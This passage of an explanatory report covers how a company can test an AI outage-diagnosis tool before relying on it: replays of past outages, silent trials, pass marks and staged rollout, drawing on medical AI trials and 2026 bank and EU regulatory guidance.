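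The company should also test a simple rule, such as blaming whichever service changed most recently. If that rule is right in half of the outages and the tool is right in 58%, the tool's advantage over the rule is only 8 points. If the company already has a tool, it should include that tool in the same test. The engineers, the tools and the rule should all be compared on the same outages with the same information. An engineer's theory from 3:20 isn't a fair comparison for the tool's answer at 3:05, because the engineer had 15 more minutes of evidence.

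The pass mark should depend on how much time right answers save and wrong ones waste. If a right answer saves b minutes and a wrong one wastes c minutes, the tool shortens outages on average only if it is right more often than c/(b + c). If a right answer saves ten minutes, the pass mark is 80% when a wrong one wastes 40 minutes, 67% when it wastes 20 and 33% when it wastes five. The tool's 58% accuracy is enough only if a wrong answer wastes less than about 14 minutes, and given the trial's interval, the true limit could be anywhere from 8 to 24 minutes. The company can roughly measure the time wasted in a drill, by giving engineers an old outage with a plausible wrong diagnosis and timing how long they take to abandon the diagnosis.

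An average can hide the errors that do the most damage. The clinicians who worked on Toronto's blocked-kidney model decided that missing a blocked kidney was the worst mistake, so the team set the cut-off to catch 90% of blocked kidneys, as *The silent trial* describes. The first version met that target but was useless because it flagged every kidney. A target for the most harmful error therefore also needs a limit on false alarms. For the hosting company, the worst error might be a diagnosis that leads an engineer to restore an old backup over good data. The company could decide in advance not to buy the tool if the replay produces even one such answer. If none appear in 160 outages, the true rate of this error could still be nearly 2%, by the rule of three.

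The company's last step is to write down its forecast and the result that would make it withdraw the tool. Suppose it will withdraw the tool for getting fewer than 25 of the first 50 outages right. A tool with a true accuracy of 60% would have about a 6% chance of being withdrawn through bad luck, and a tool with a true accuracy of 40% would have about a 90% chance of being withdrawn.

Banking has had this kind of rule since 1996, when the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published a test for models that forecast trading losses. Each day, a bank estimates the loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred, and supervisors count the days out of 250 when it lost more than it estimated. Four or fewer such days are acceptable. With ten or more, supervisors presume the model is faulty and make the bank hold more capital. From five to nine, the penalty rises with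 the count, because a sound model has five or more such days about 11% of the time but almost never has ten.

### Which decisions can a replay carry alone?

A replay can usually justify rejecting a tool. Leaked answers and picking the best of many versions both inflate scores, so a tool that still does worse than always blaming the latest change is unlikely to do better in live use. The main exception is when the replay reconstructs the incidents poorly, so before rejecting a tool, engineers should read a sample of its failures and check that the snapshot included the logs it needed.

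A replay can also justify cutting a list of eight vendors to two or blocking an update that breaks what used to work, and it can show what a trial should test most closely. Here the replay found that the tool was weak on new types of outage, so the company was right to run its trial during the database move. It would have learned little about how the tool handles such outages from a trial in a quiet quarter.

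Checking the records first can also shorten a silent trial. Joshi and colleagues think the Toronto team could have saved time and resources by comparing its two groups of patients before the silent trial. They are probably right, but the fault was in the image files, so comparing the patients alone would have missed it. Putting one new image through the old pipeline and comparing the files would have taken an afternoon.

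A replay can't test the live data feed, and it can't count false alarms unless the company also replays quiet periods. A silent trial can do both, and it can measure things other than accuracy. In Toronto, the team found that an untrained user could get an answer in under a minute. They also asked 44 patients and families about the use of AI in their care, and 68% supported it.

Measuring how the tool affects the people using it requires a staged rollout, in which some engineers or some outages get the tool before others. The fairest way is to decide at random, when the first alarm goes off, whether the engineers will see the tool's answer. But a single company may never have enough outages for a clear result. If outage lengths have a standard deviation of 60 minutes, reliably detecting an average reduction of ten minutes takes about 1,130 outages, or more than 11 years' worth at about 100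 a year. Detecting an increase from 60% to 75% in how often the engineers' first theory is right would take fewer outages, about 300, but that is still three years' worth.

Another reason to stage the rollout of a tool that acts is that nobody has seen what its actions do. Usually, the tool first proposes fixes for an engineer to approve, then carries out the fixes that are easy to reverse. People handle the rest until the tool has a record they can judge.

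### What do official bodies ask for in late 2026?

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the main US guidance on bank models, which large banks had used since 2011. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists temporal validation, or testing on later periods, among the things a developer may do. It treats back-testing as one way to compare a model's output with what really happened. Under the guidance, validation should generally come before a model's first use. A bank that can't wait should tell the people concerned about the model's limits, and restrict its use or watch it more closely. The same principles apply to a bought product, even when the vendor won't share its code or data.

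The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. It excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it wouldn't cover a language-model agent that diagnoses outages at a large bank. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a notice the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announcing that the agencies plan to ask for outside views on banks' use of these tools.

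In November the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners, whose title is the US government's current term for all AI. Its main principle is that controls could increase with the harm a failure might do, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. Its example is a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, and may monitor rare harmful events as well as average performance. The framework sets no requirements.

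State supervisors oversee about 79% of American banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank still has to choose its own pass mark for a replay.

European law is firmer, but the relevant part doesn't apply yet. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be tested before they go on the market or into use, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit their purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 9*. Testing in real-world conditions is optional. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply to the uses listed in the act from December 2, 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial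 intelligence* confirms. They will apply to systems built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). An advisory tool for website outages would probably not count as high-risk, though a tool that controls critical infrastructure might.

The requirement to set the measures and thresholds beforehand is the most useful part for a buyer in any industry. A replay on well-chosen past cases could presumably meet much of it, since the act doesn't require a live test.

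For medicine, Joshi and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration's good-practice principles, which recommend test data that represent the intended patients, tests under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after deployment. Joshi and colleagues object that monitoring a model's performance isn't enough, because the aim is better patient outcomes. The principles also concern the device itself, whereas Van Calster and colleagues would have each hospital run its own validation before using a model.

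In 2023, many American hospitals used predictive models that they had not checked on their own data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports, from a national survey that year, that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias in the same way. Hospitals with higher operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to do these checks. The results are self-reported, the checks could have been thorough or brief, and the share of hospitals doing them may have risen since 2023.

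### Is a replay enough for a tool that only advises?

Some buyers will reasonably ask why an advisory tool needs more than a replay. An engineer checks its answers against the logs and ignores the wrong ones, and the company can switch the tool off in a minute. A silent trial takes months, and the vendor may replace the model before the trial ends. Joshi and colleagues favor prospective testing but concede that it is expensive and that even flexible trial designs may not keep up with improvements in AI. The OCC's principle of matching controls to consequences also supports lighter testing for this kind of tool.

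The first argument for making silent trials standard is that hospitals found some failures only when they connected a model to live data, including problems with medication records in Michigan and image files in Toronto. The harm from wrong advice is also harder to see than the argument for replay assumes. El Arab and colleagues found signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough checking, among the failures in studies of clinical AI after development. An engineer who spends half an hour on a false lead may never report that it came from the tool.

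A silent trial often costs less than people assume, because the company needs the live connection anyway if it is going to use the tool. Running a system like Volvo's, at a median of $8.69 per incident, would cost about $435 for 50 outages. Scoring the answers, at two hours per outage, would take 100 hours of an experienced engineer's time, but the company should be spending much of that time on outage reports regardless.

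The company can also estimate how much time it would lose by delaying deployment. If wrong answers waste only five minutes, a tool that is right 58% of the time saves about 3.7 minutes per outage, so hiding its answers during a 50-outage trial gives up about three hours. If wrong answers waste 40 minutes, showing the tool's answers would lengthen each outage by 11 minutes, or about nine hours over 50 outages. A company that doesn't know how much time a wrong answer wastes could therefore lose more time by skipping the trial than by running it.

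A company can introduce an advisory tool without a fully silent trial by having the engineer on call write down a first theory before seeing the tool's answer. The company gets most of the data of a silent trial and some of the tool's benefit from the first day. However, engineers lose a minute or two at the start of each outage, and they may stop writing serious theories once they trust the tool. This arrangement seems acceptable when the tool can't change anything, its errors are quick to spot, and it has already met a standard set in advance for the replay. A hospital alert that could lead to an unnecessary drug or scan doesn't meet those conditions and should go through a silent trial first.

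The hosting company's figures support a limited launch. If its drill shows that a wrong diagnosis wastes 15 minutes, the tool would lengthen outages by about half a minute on average, so the company would have no reason to switch it on everywhere. The tool would save about five minutes per outage on familiar types, where it is right 80% of the time, but waste about five on new types. The company could show the tool's answer only when the alert closely resembles an earlier outage. Some new faults will look familiar at first, so the engineers should expect the real saving to be smaller and record which outages the filter misclassified.
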